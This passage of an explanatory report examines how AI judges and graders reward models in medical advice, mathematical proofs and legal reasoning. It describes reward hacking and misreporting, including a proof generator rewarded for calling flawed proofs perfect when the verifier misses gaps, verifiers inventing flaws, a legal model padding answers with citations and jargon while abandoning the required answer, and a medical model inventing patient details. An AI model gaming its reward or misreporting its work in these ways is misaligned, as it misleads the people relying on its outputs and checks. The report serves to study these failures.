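Liévin and colleagues also compared the physicians' preferences on the same 97 cases with scores from an AI judge, which rated the consultations from 1 to 5 using a checklist written for each case. Where the physicians preferred the trained model, the judge typically scored it 0.61 points higher than the untrained one. In the 12 cases where they preferred the untrained model or called a tie, the judge still typically scored the trained model 0.31 points higher.

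The judge's scores therefore partly predicted which consultations physicians would like, but they were biased towards the trained model. Liévin and colleagues suggest that this is because the model had been trained to increase similar scores. The bias is a small, direct example of the judge–expert gap, in a model that physicians liked. A developer who relied on the judge alone would probably have missed most of the cases where training hadn't helped.

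### Rubrics based on what happened next

Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *CLR-voyance*, used real admission records to train a model to advise hospital doctors. They split each record into an earlier and a later part. The model being trained receives only the earlier part. A second AI model receives both and uses the later part to write a question, a reference answer and a rubric. For example, the earlier part might show that a patient is taking the antibiotic vancomycin, and the question might be whether the dose needs changing. The later part shows what the doctors did.

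Rubrics of this kind tie the reward to the care patients actually received instead of an AI model's general idea of a good answer, so they depend on that care having been right. Nagar and colleagues left out patients who died or returned to hospital within two years. This makes it more likely that the care was right, but it can't show that every decision was the best one. Some criteria also referred to later events that nobody could have predicted, so a reasonable answer could lose credit for not mentioning them.

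Nagar and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, then merged the trained model with the original by keeping only roughly the largest 15% of the changes training had made to its weights. On new cases, the judge gave the original model 75.3% of the available credit, the trained model 78.0% and the merged model 84.9%. GPT-5 scored 77.8%.

### Surgeons and family physicians

Four physicians then compared the merged model's answers with those of three other models, without knowing which model wrote which answer. Two orthopaedic surgeons judged spine and orthopaedic cases, and two family physicians judged obesity-related cases. The table shows how often they preferred the merged model, excluding ties. The last column covers only the pairs on which the two family physicians agreed.

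| Compared with | Surgeons | Family physicians | Family physicians, where both agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.6% | 48.0% | 37.0% of 27 pairs |
| HuatuoGPT-o1, an open medical model | 94.2% | 82.2% | 98.4% of 61 pairs |
| Qwen3-8B, the model before training | 89.5% | 62.7% | 72.9% of 48 pairs |

Both groups preferred the merged model to the same model before training, which is the most direct comparison for judging the training. The family physicians' preference was less clear, and they agreed with each other in preferring the untrained model in 13 of the 48 pairs. Overall, they were evenly split between the merged model and GPT-5, but when they agreed with each other, they usually chose GPT-5.

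The two groups wanted different things from an answer. One surgeon praised the model for covering every possibility, because a doctor who misses something can face charges of negligence. A family physician wanted the answer at the start and objected to long lists of tests because hospitals have limited resources. Neither preference is unreasonable, but the difference means that whether doctors prefer a model depends partly on which doctors one asks.

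Length may explain much of the result. The merged model's answers averaged about 8,300 characters, against about 3,000 for GPT-5. The longer answer won 88.9% of the surgeons' decisive comparisons and 64.3% of the family physicians'. Nagar and colleagues say that the preferences kept the same direction after they controlled for length, except between the merged model and GPT-5 on the family physicians' cases. But the merged model's answer was nearly always the longer one, so the study can do little to show whether clinicians preferred its content or its length.

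The surgeons also decided quickly. Their median times were 13 and 18 seconds, compared with 55 and 36 for the family physicians. Nobody can read 8,300 characters in 18 seconds, let alone check them against a hospital record. Some physicians would already have read the merged-model answer, because each compared it with three others in turn, but many of these verdicts must have been based on overall impressions.

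### What closer grading found

In a slower task that shows more about the AI judge, the same four physicians first reviewed the machine-written rubrics. They marked each criterion as suitable or not, and could edit or add criteria. Across 230 reviews, they accepted 89.1% of the criteria and changed very few. One surgeon made most of the edits, while the family physicians only reordered criteria and rejected 6% of them. The physicians approved the finished rubrics, but a model had written nearly all of the content, and people shown a plausible list may not think of what it leaves out.

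The physicians then graded the merged model's answers against these rubrics. The AI judge, Qwen3-32B, agreed with them on 76.7% of the verdicts. Part of that agreement would occur by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.767-0.60}{1-0.60}\approx 0.42$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side says "yes". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A kappa of 0.42 is moderate on the scale Nagar and colleagues cite, though they call it "substantial". The two physicians in each group agreed with each other much more, at 0.70. The judge agreed with them most on accuracy criteria (0.53) and least on communication (0.24).

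Unlike most tests of judges, this one used answers from a model already trained on rubric rewards. Adding the same figures for the untrained model's answers would show whether training had widened the gap.

Grading against specific criteria also made the physicians more consistent. The family physicians' agreement was barely above chance when they chose between whole answers (kappa of 0.05) but much higher when they graded single criteria (kappa of 0.66).

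It also revealed serious faults. The physicians' written comments include 37 about content with no basis in the patient's record. In 14 cases, the model described a 45-year-old man with a heart attack when the patient was a woman of 70 or 74. Physicians also noted that the model took a 91-year-old patient to be 45, invented blood-gas values that reversed a diagnosis, and proposed new drugs without mentioning the ones the patient was already taking. Most of the comments came from one family physician, so they don't reliably show how common the faults were. They do show that a model can win most blinded comparisons and still make errors that would alarm a doctor who noticed them.

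### Doctor-R1

In *DOCTOR-R1*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) also trained Qwen3-8B on conversations with simulated patients. An AI judge scores each turn on eight qualities, including safety, accuracy and empathy, and also scores the final diagnosis. A serious safety failure sets the turn's reward to −1, regardless of the other scores. When Lai and colleagues removed this rule and a similar one for bad reasoning and inaccuracy, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.8% to 1.8%, as counted by their own evaluator.

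Two licensed physicians rated the model's clinical skills from 1 to 5 and placed it near GPT-5 and Baichuan-M2, a medical model four times its size. Five people without medical training compared its conversations with those of four other models, and it came first for coherence, clarity, empathy and keeping to a doctor's role. They could judge how a patient might feel about the conversation, but not whether the advice was right. The clearest improvement over the model's own starting version was in GPT-4.1's grading of 500 HealthBench cases, where the score rose from 25.1 to 36.3. Such a rise doesn't prove that the answers got better, for the reasons given in the last section.

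### How the study designs compare

| | Liévin and colleagues | Nagar and colleagues | Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Panel of board-certified physicians, number not given | Two surgeons and two family physicians | Two physicians |
| Knew which model was which? | No | No | No |
| Main comparison | The same model before training | The same model before training, and two others | GPT-5 and a larger medical model |
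| What clinicians judged | Eight dimensions, including completeness and invented facts | Overall preference, then single criteria for the trained model only | Ratings of clinical skills |

The study by Liévin and colleagues has the strongest design because it varies only the training and uses separate questions about facts and completeness. Its main weakness is that it has 97 evaluations for 97 cases, apparently one per case, so we can't tell how often a second physician would have agreed. In the study by Nagar and colleagues, the second physician often disagreed with the first.

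None of the three studies had clinicians list the important omissions in both models' answers. Doing so would have tested the weakness that AI judges showed most clearly in earlier sections. Each model's developers also ran its evaluation, and all the patients were either simulated or taken from past records.

### Why these results differ from the falling scores

One possible reason is that clinicians and AI judges prefer different answers. Mahmoud and colleagues and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* both measured the decline with AI judges, which rated long answers poorly. Some doctors might have liked those answers. Nagar and colleagues had five AI models choose between the merged model's answers and GPT-5's on the surgeons' cases. The AI models matched the surgeons' agreed choice in 0% to 41% of pairs, and GPT-5 always chose its own answer. When the merged model was compared with the untrained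 Qwen3-8B instead, the AI models matched the surgeons in 50% to 88% of pairs. Different preferences therefore can't be the whole explanation, because the AI judges in this study also mostly favoured the trained model over its starting point.

The starting model's capability doesn't explain much by itself either. Gemini 3.5 Flash is far more capable than the models whose scores fell, and may have had more good behaviour for the reward to reinforce. But the other two studies started with Qwen3-8B, whose appropriateness score more than halved in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

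Giving the judge reliable information to grade against may matter more than making it more capable. Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judge made few errors, but the overall quality ratings fell. The judges in the three clinician studies graded against the correct diagnosis, an expert standard or a record of later care. Such references probably make it harder for a model to earn credit for statements that are merely plausible, but they don't prevent such statements, as the invented heart attacks show.

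Reward design is another likely cause. Liévin et al. and Lai et al. both let a serious error cancel credit earned elsewhere, and the ResidencyRL reward also penalises long consultations. The CLR-voyance reward is closer to an ordinary weighted checklist, with negative points for unsafe content, and its model is the one that wrote very long answers. This fits the argument that adding up criteria encourages models to cover more points. The surgeons valued the extra coverage, but the family physicians often didn't.

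Conversations may also suit this kind of training better than single answers. A model that writes one long reply can earn credit by mentioning everything that might be relevant, but in a simulated consultation it has to ask the patient for the hidden fact and then use it. The physicians' strongest preference in the ResidencyRL study was for this skill.

Finally, the models that clinicians evaluated may not have trained long enough, or moved far enough from their starting points, for the damage to appear. Liévin and colleagues say their training run was too short to show how far this kind of reward can be pushed. Nagar and colleagues discarded most of the weight changes before the physicians saw any answers, which may have worked somewhat like the KL penalty that restored appropriateness in the last section. All of these explanations are inferences from comparing studies that differ in many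 ways. A direct test would give clinicians blinded answers from several points in a single run, including points after the reference judges' scores have started to fall.

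## Proof-writing models trained against AI graders

A mathematical proof fails when one essential step is wrong, even if the rest looks good. This makes false credit easier to define in mathematics than in medicine, where competent doctors often want different things from an answer. But someone still has to find the wrong step, and a model in training writes far more proofs than mathematicians could read.

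### Why correct answers don't teach valid proofs

Developers long avoided this problem by training on questions with a known final answer, which ordinary software can compare with the model's. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues that this doesn't teach a model to write proofs, because a model can get the full reward for a right answer reached through faulty reasoning, and because many theorems have no final answer to compare. The paper adds that models trained this way often call a proof valid despite obvious flaws.

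Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, print an example. The problem asks for every function $f$ from integers to integers that satisfies

$$f(2x)+2f(y)=f(f(x+y))$$

for all integers $x$ and $y$. The solutions are $f(x)=0$ and $f(x)=2x+c$, where $c$ is any integer. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small model, tried functions of the form $ax+b$, found both solutions and then asserted that there were no others. Software that compares answers would give it full marks. A human evaluator gave it 1 point out of 7, because most of the work lies in ruling out every other function.

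On another problem, about polynomials, Qwen3-4B-Thinking tested small examples, guessed the pattern and got the complete answer. QED-Nano, the model that Qu and colleagues had trained to write proofs, used a sound method but overlooked one case, so its answer was incomplete. The evaluator gave the guess 1 point and the incomplete proof 4. A final-answer reward would have been 1 for the guess and 0 for the proof, so GRPO would have reinforced the guessing.

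### What a lenient grader would reward

An AI judge can read the whole argument but may assess it differently from a mathematician. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference using five AI models' attempts at 272 university-level problems. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours scoring the proofs from 0 to 1, and seven AI judges scored the same proofs. A score of 0.9 or more counted as a pass.

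The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to that figure, passing 72.2%, but the match is misleading. It passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts failed and failed 12.3% of the proofs that they passed:

$$0.677\times(1-0.123)+0.323\times0.396\approx0.594+0.128=0.722$$

The two kinds of error nearly cancel in the total, but about 18% of the passes (0.128 out of 0.722) were false credit. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge overall, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%.

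Two of the problems asked for a proof of a false statement, and they give an idea of what such a judge would pay for in training. In an algebra problem, one model "proved" the statement by claiming that the polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain, which is a well-known falsehood. A human evaluator gave this answer 0. Nearly every AI judge gave 0.9 to answers that invented algebraic facts in this way, and GPT-5.2 Pro called one such argument "mathematically sound and well-structured". (The human scores weren't all 0. Another model got 0.25 because its work actually showed that the statement was false, though it didn't notice.)

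The other problem was about minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the lowest total weight that join every point in a network. Models had to prove that a network has only one such tree if and only if two conditions hold, but one direction of this claim is false. Some models gave a counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 accepted the counterexample but awarded only 0.75, because the answer hadn't proved the statement as posed. Gemini 3 Pro took off a tenth for the same reason, though it called the insight "superior to the flawed problem statement".

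Human evaluators sometimes gave these answers low scores too, but for a better reason. GPT-5 Pro noticed the error but then claimed that one of the two conditions was equivalent to having a single tree. The evaluator called that claim wrong and gave the answer only 0.25 because of it. DeepSeek-V3 had given the answer 0.75, and its comment explaining the score called the claim accurate.

Two problems are too few to show how often this happens. But if a training set included a false statement, and the judge gave 0.9 to an invented proof of it and 0.75 to a refutation, GRPO would reinforce the invented proof. Problems collected from the internet do include false statements. Qu and colleagues took theirs partly from a mathematics forum and had a small model remove the ones that looked wrong or ambiguous.

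Judges also gave partial credit to proofs that didn't address the problem. One model answered the spanning-tree problem with an unrelated argument about computational difficulty, and GPT-5.2 Pro gave it 0.25 for being coherent. Such credit can do more harm in training than on a test, because GRPO strongly reinforces the irrelevant proof if every other attempt at a hard problem scores 0.

### How DeepSeek trained a grader

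Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained their own grader, which they call a verifier. They then used it to train the model that writes the proofs, called the generator.

DeepSeek first had one of its earlier models attempt 17,503 proof problems from an online collection of competition problems. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the attempts, giving 1 if the proof was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic was sound but details were wrong or missing, and 0 if it had a fatal error or gap.

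The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a model solution, lists the faults it finds and gives a score $s'$. If the mathematicians' score was $s$, its reward is

$$R_{\text{format}}\times R_{\text{score}},\qquad R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output follows the required layout and 0 otherwise.

This reward depends only on the score, not on the reasons for it. Suppose a proof assumes what it sets out to prove, and the mathematicians gave it 0. A verifier that also scores it 0 earns a reward of 1, whether it identifies the circular argument or cites an algebra mistake that isn't there. If the verifier predicts that a proof is bad, it can therefore make up a flaw without lowering its reward.

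General-purpose models have a similar weakness. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven of them on 888 AI-written proofs that experts had annotated in detail. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% with an explanation that matched the experts' account of what was wrong. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with wrong or incomplete reasons.

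DeepSeek's remedy was a second grader, the meta-verifier, which checks the first one's work. Mathematicians scored the verifier's analyses on whether the faults existed and whether they justified the score, and Shao and colleagues trained the meta-verifier to predict those ratings. They then added its rating to the verifier's reward:

$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\times R_{\text{score}}\times R_{\text{meta}}$$

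The right score with an invented flaw now earns 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, provided that the meta-verifier recognises the invention.

On proofs kept out of training, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's own scores stayed as accurate as before. But the verifier had just been trained to get higher scores from the meta-verifier, so some rise was to be expected whether or not the analyses had improved.

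Kong and colleagues provide a more independent test, because they compared their verifiers with experts' labels. They rewarded one verifier only for the right verdict and another for the right verdict with sound reasons. The first rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs and the second 72.1%, while the share of valid proofs they accepted was nearly the same (65.5% and 66.1%). The test had only 94 proofs, so the improvement amounts to a few proofs at most, but it suggests that rewarding sound reasons also leads to better verdicts.

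### Rewarding the generator for admitting faults

With the verifier in place, Shao and colleagues could train the generator on its scores. They noticed that the generator, when asked to write a proof and assess it in the same output, tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws in it. So they made the self-assessment part of the reward:

$$R=R_{\text{format}}\times(0.76\,R_Y+0.24\,R_Z),\qquad R_Z=R_{\text{score}}\times R_{\text{meta}}$$

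$R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_Z$ measures the generator's self-assessment by how close its score is to the verifier's and how sound its analysis is. The table shows the generator's highest possible reward in each case.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for its own proof | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
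| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A generator that fails to prove the result receives a reward of 0.24 if it admits the failure and zero if it claims success. Fixing the proof brings a much higher reward, so the generator is encouraged to look for faults and repair them before it finishes.

However, the generator's honesty is judged against the verifier's score, so the reward teaches it to admit only the faults that the verifier detects. Suppose a proof has a real gap that the verifier misses, so it scores the proof 1. A generator that points out the gap and gives itself 0.5 can earn at most 0.88, but one that calls the same proof perfect can earn 1. This is a smaller version of the perverse incentive that the AI judges created in the spanning-tree problem.

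### Labelling new proofs without mathematicians

As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler, and mathematicians needed longer to find them. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labelling of new proofs, which they needed to keep improving the verifier. The verifier analyses each proof $n$ times. If an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier assesses that analysis $m$ times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of the assessments confirm the fault. If at least $k$ of the analyses that gave the lowest score are valid, the proof receives that score as its label. If no reported fault is confirmed, the label is 1. Any other proof goes to a mathematician or is left out of the training set.

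For example, suppose $n$ is 8, $k$ is 2, and three of the eight analyses score a proof 0. If the meta-verifier confirms two of the three, the label is 0. If it confirms only one, the proof is too uncertain to label.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced mathematicians entirely. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they don't give a rate. The procedure is good at removing invented flaws, since each one has to be confirmed by a majority of checks. It is weaker against gaps that the verifier always misses. A proof with such a gap gets a label of 1, and the next version of the verifier is trained on it as an example of a valid proof.

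Mathematicians judged that the final model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and they gave it 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human contestant scored 90. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. The mathematicians' marks show that the verifier could pick out sound proofs on these problems, but not how the generator's ordinary, unfiltered proofs changed during training, which Shao and colleagues measured with the verifier.

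### QED-Nano and a search for reward hacking

Qu and colleagues used a simpler method on a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate several thousand proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then trained it using GRPO, with an ordinary AI judge, GPT-OSS-20B, grading its proofs. For each problem, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme with points for intermediate results, a list of claims that earn no points, and deductions for particular mistakes. The judge used this scheme to mark each proof from 0 to 7.

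They chose this judge with a test designed for training. For proof $j$ of problem $i$, they took the mark $r_{ij}$ and subtracted the average mark for that problem:

$$A_{ij}=r_{ij}-\bar r_i$$

They then measured how far the judge's values of $A_{ij}$ were from the human graders' on 438 solutions to 22 problems. A judge that gave every proof one point too many would do perfectly on this test. This suits GRPO, which also compares each answer with its group's average and would ignore the extra point. GPT-OSS-20B was off by an average of 1.21 points with the strictest of five prompts, and by 1.36 to 1.57 with the others. An error of 1.21 is not small on a seven-point scale, so one might expect the policy to find errors to exploit.

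The table shows the model's percentage scores at each stage. Gemini 3 Pro graded the proofs in the two proof benchmarks, while IMO-AnswerBench scores only final answers.

| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |

Reinforcement learning made almost no difference on IMO-ProofBench but added more than 11 points on ProofBench. It also added 10 points on IMO-AnswerBench, which is reassuring because a persuasive but empty argument doesn't help there and the model never trained on answer-only questions.

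A team member with long experience assessing AI-written proofs then read a sample and looked for signs that the model was exploiting its grader. Qu and colleagues report "no clear evidence of reward hacking" against Gemini 3 Pro, though the AI grader was occasionally slightly more generous than the human one. This is an exception to the pattern in the medical runs, where reward and quality diverged.

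The published annotations cover two attempts at each of 14 problems, one by the model alone and one by the model inside a system that repeatedly checked and revised its proofs. By a count of the notes, the evaluator thought the AI grader or its marking scheme was too generous on nine of the 28 attempts, and never described either as too harsh. Most of the differences were a point or two, but the AI grader gave 7 to a geometry proof from the 2025 Olympiad that the evaluator gave 0. The proof consisted of pages of algebra that used one symbol for two different things, contained a wrong formula and skipped long calculations by calling them straightforward.

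Qu and colleagues don't regard that proof as deliberate hacking, because other models often tried the same approach. But if a judge gives full marks to long calculations that it can't follow, training will produce more of them, whether or not the hacking is deliberate. The evaluator also noted QED-Nano's strong preference for heavy computation in geometry, and accepted one such proof based on the AI grader's verdict because it was too complicated to check.

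A check of this size can rule out only frequent hacking. If a kind of cheating appears in a fraction $q$ of a model's proofs, the chance that 28 independent proofs contain none of it is $(1-q)^{28}$. This stays above 5% as long as $q$ is below about 10%, so a model that cheats in one proof out of ten would still have about a 5% chance of passing. Counting the 14 problems, rather than treating all 28 proofs as independent, puts the limit nearer 20%. Many of the attempts also earned few points from any grader, so they offered little chance to detect undeserved credit.

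The evaluator's assessments were also compared with those of the wrong judge for this purpose, Gemini 3 Pro, which never graded proofs during training. Any tricks the policy learned would be most likely to work on GPT-OSS-20B, which supplied the reward. A stronger test would take proofs from the beginning and end of the run, select those that GPT-OSS-20B marked highly, and have mathematicians grade them without knowing which stage each came from.

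### Requiring eight checks to agree

Because one reading can miss an error, Kong and colleagues' automatic proof-grading pipeline has a trained verifier read each proof eight times. The proof passes only if the verifier accepts it all eight times. They call this pessimistic verification.

It would work extremely well against independent errors. A single reading by their verifier accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and 23.0% of invalid ones. If each reading were a fresh draw with those odds, the chance of eight acceptances in a row would be

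$$0.230^8\approx0.000008\quad\text{(invalid)},\qquad 0.814^8\approx0.19\quad\text{(valid)}$$

The pipeline would then accept about eight invalid proofs in a million, but it would also throw away four valid proofs out of five.

On the 94 test proofs, the eight-reading rule accepted 15.0% of the invalid proofs and 79.4% of the valid ones. The readings are clearly far from independent, as one would expect when the same model reads the same proof eight times. If the model fails to recognize an error on the first reading, it will usually miss it on the eighth too.

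A simple model fits the figures for invalid proofs. Suppose that 15% of them contain a flaw the verifier never catches, and that it misses the flaws in the other 85% about 9.4% of the time. In one reading, it then accepts 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.094 ≈ 0.23 of the invalid proofs, as observed. Over eight readings, it catches practically all of the second group and none of the first, so it still accepts 15%, and under this model more readings would not lower that figure.

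Pessimistic verification, used as a training reward, would give the policy little reason to learn a trick that gets past the verifier half the time, because that trick would get past eight independent readings only once in 256 attempts. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic task, the policies similarly stopped exploiting a trigger that worked only half the time. A trick that always works would still pass all eight readings, so pessimistic verification should remove the unreliable exploits and leave the reliable ones, which do the most damage in training. Kong and colleagues used the rule only to grade a benchmark, so nobody has tested this prediction on their verifier.

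False rejections rise because one mistaken objection is enough to fail a proof. Here they rose only from 18.6% to 20.6%, again because the readings mostly agreed. A pickier grader might wrongly reject more proofs. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs in the main test, and in 94 of them it treated a conventional omission, an equivalent wording or a choice of notation as a serious error. If a grader raised such an objection at random in 5% of its readings, the eight-reading rule would reject a third of all valid proofs. DeepSeek's labelling procedure guards against this by having the meta-verifier confirm each objection before it counts.

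### How reliable current graders are

Kong and colleagues' main test also shows how differently general-purpose models grade.

| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% |

These proofs were harder to grade than most, because the researchers had selected ones that received conflicting verdicts from repeated AI readings. Even so, all five graders were more likely to accept a valid proof than an invalid one, so random errors at these rates would only slow training down. But the errors don't look random. Nearly nine in ten of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted had flaws in their reasoning or structure, such as a missing part of the argument. A grader has to follow the whole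 proof to notice such flaws.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested graders on partial marks as well. They used 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, many with subtle errors, which experts had marked from 0 to 7. Their main measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance like the kappa in the last section but also takes account of how far apart two marks are:

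$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the number of solutions that received mark $i$ from one grader and $j$ from the other, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected by chance. A three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement.

Two experts agreed at 0.76. Even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, the AI models stayed below 0.70, which Ospanov and colleagues take as the minimum for automated marking. Without those aids, the best model reached only 0.53. This lower figure is more worrying for training on new problems, because nobody has written solutions to them. DeepSeek's verifier also grades proofs without a written solution, although it had the benefit of training on experts' scores.

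The graders again erred mostly by giving too many points. In a detailed comparison of four models with full marking information, three did so. Gemini 3 Pro, which graded QED-Nano's proofs, gave 1.35 points too many on average, and its agreement with the experts was only 0.45. In the check by Qu and colleagues, the same model had seemed to give only slightly too many points. The difference may come from the solutions, since small errors in an otherwise good proof are harder to spot than the gross failures in many of QED-Nano's attempts.

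Taking the most common mark from 16 attempts left Gemini 3 Pro's agreement unchanged at 0.45, partly because the researchers had set the models to give nearly the same output each time. A more elaborate method raised its agreement to 0.63 and cut its average excess to 0.34 points. In this method, the model writes a justification for every possible mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rates how fair the competing marks are, spending most of its computation on the most likely ones. This requires a reference solution and many more calls to the judge, so it would be expensive to use on every proof in a training run.

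### Letting software check every step

Mathematics, unlike medicine and law, has an alternative to AI graders. A model can write its proof in the programming language Lean, and software checks every step against fixed logical rules. Confident phrasing and professional-looking notation don't affect the check, so a model can't earn credit for a wrong proof by making it sound right.

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used Lean as the only source of reward. Each proof earns 1 if Lean accepts all of it and 0 otherwise. They added credit for individual steps, because a proof that fails at its last step contains more good work than one that fails at its first. If the first error in proof $Y$ is at tactic $j$, then tactic $T_k$ receives

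$$\varphi(Y,T_k)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if Lean accepts the whole proof}\\ d_1 & \text{if the proof fails and } k<j\\ d_2 & \text{if the proof fails and } k\ge j\end{cases}$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are settings for sound and failed steps. Everything after the first error counts as failed, even if Lean finds no separate fault in it, because the model was by then building on an invalid step.

With 64 attempts per problem, this training raised one model's success rate from 56.7% to 59.2% on MiniF2F, a set of mostly competition problems, and left it at about 19% on ProofNet, which covers university mathematics. The gains are modest but real. Lean supplied both the reward and the test result, which would be a serious weakness with an AI judge but is harmless here. Giving credit for single steps needs a little more care, because a step that Lean confirms is sound may still do nothing to complete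 the proof.

This kind of checking works at enormous scale. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI model, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, according to their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Certification did not require a panel of experts to read the argument first or anyone to trust an AI judge.

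Lean checks only that the proof proves the formal statement, and people still have to decide whether that statement matches what they meant. It is easy to make mistakes when translating a problem into Lean. For instance, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so it evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 unless the author specifies a different kind of number. An author who forgets this can turn a difficult inequality into a trivial one. If two assumptions accidentally contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and the model being trained can earn the full reward by deriving the contradiction.

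Many specialists can check the few lines that state a famous conjecture, but a training set may have many thousands of statements. Kim and Yun note that researchers have used language models to translate problems into formal language. A person or another model then has to judge whether each translation is faithful. The risk of false credit moves from the proof to the statement, though the statement is much shorter.

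Lean's verdict also doesn't depend on whether people can understand a proof. Five days after the release of the Riemann proof, a 76,000-line version appeared, which Michael Rubinstein confirmed by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Even that version would fill about 1,900 pages at 40 lines per page. Training a policy on Lean's verdict alone doesn't favor arguments that people can follow and learn from. Developers who want such arguments would also have to reward clarity, which would again require a human reader or an AI judge.

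## Legal models and rewards for the look of legal writing

There is less evidence from law than from medicine or mathematics. No published study appears to have had lawyers grade a legal model's answers before and after training on an AI judge's rewards.

*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on Chinese court cases, with Gemini 3 Pro supplying some of the rewards. Three people with legal training then compared the trained model's reasoning with that of either the original Qwen3-8B or DeepSeek-R1 on 500 questions, without knowing which model wrote which answer. The paper reports that their verdicts matched Gemini 3 Pro's 84% of the time, but not which model they preferred. Imitating worked examples raised the model's average score on a Chinese legal benchmark from 0.641 to 0.767, and reinforcement learning then raised it only to 0.779.

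The other evidence is less direct. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model on a hand-made formula and compared its answers with known correct ones. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) trained a model on one AI judge's scores and tested it with another, using criteria drawn from court rulings. In *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI judges predict preferences that law students had checked.

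### Rewarding citations, jargon and length

Sahoo and Shenk used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on 16 yes-or-no tasks from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. One task asks whether a piece of evidence is hearsay, and another whether a court has jurisdiction over a defendant. The prompt told the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", but the reward took no account of the answer:

$$r=1.0\,\tilde c+0.7\,\tilde l+0.3\,\tilde w$$

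Here $\tilde c$ stands for the number of citations, $\tilde l$ for the number of legal terms and $\tilde w$ for the number of words. Each is measured in standard deviations from the untrained model's average, capped at 3 in either direction. The experiment used no AI judge, so it shows what a policy may do if it is rewarded for these features, but not whether real AI judges favour them.

The table gives the results on 320 new questions.

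| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per answer | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per answer | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per answer | 107 | 193 |
| Share of answers in the required format | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy on all questions | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Accuracy where the model gave an answer | 0.556 | 0.657 |

Accuracy collapsed because the model stopped giving answers in the required format. When it did use the format, it was right slightly more often than before training, but that figure is based on only about 35 answers. On a separate set of 84 questions, the trained model answered only five and got one right. These are too few answers to show whether the model kept its ability to reason about law.

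The correct answer to one question about a consumer contract was "yes". Before training, the model's whole response was "Answer: Yes". After training, it wrote 203 words without answering the question. It discussed severability, the principle that the rest of a contract survives if one provision is invalid. This response contained no citations and none of the legal terms that the reward counted.

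Length had the smallest weight in the formula but changed the most. This is probably because any answer can grow by a few words, whereas the untrained model rarely cited a case, so GRPO had few citations to reinforce. Lyu and colleagues' mathematics policy also tended to exploit patterns it already produced often.

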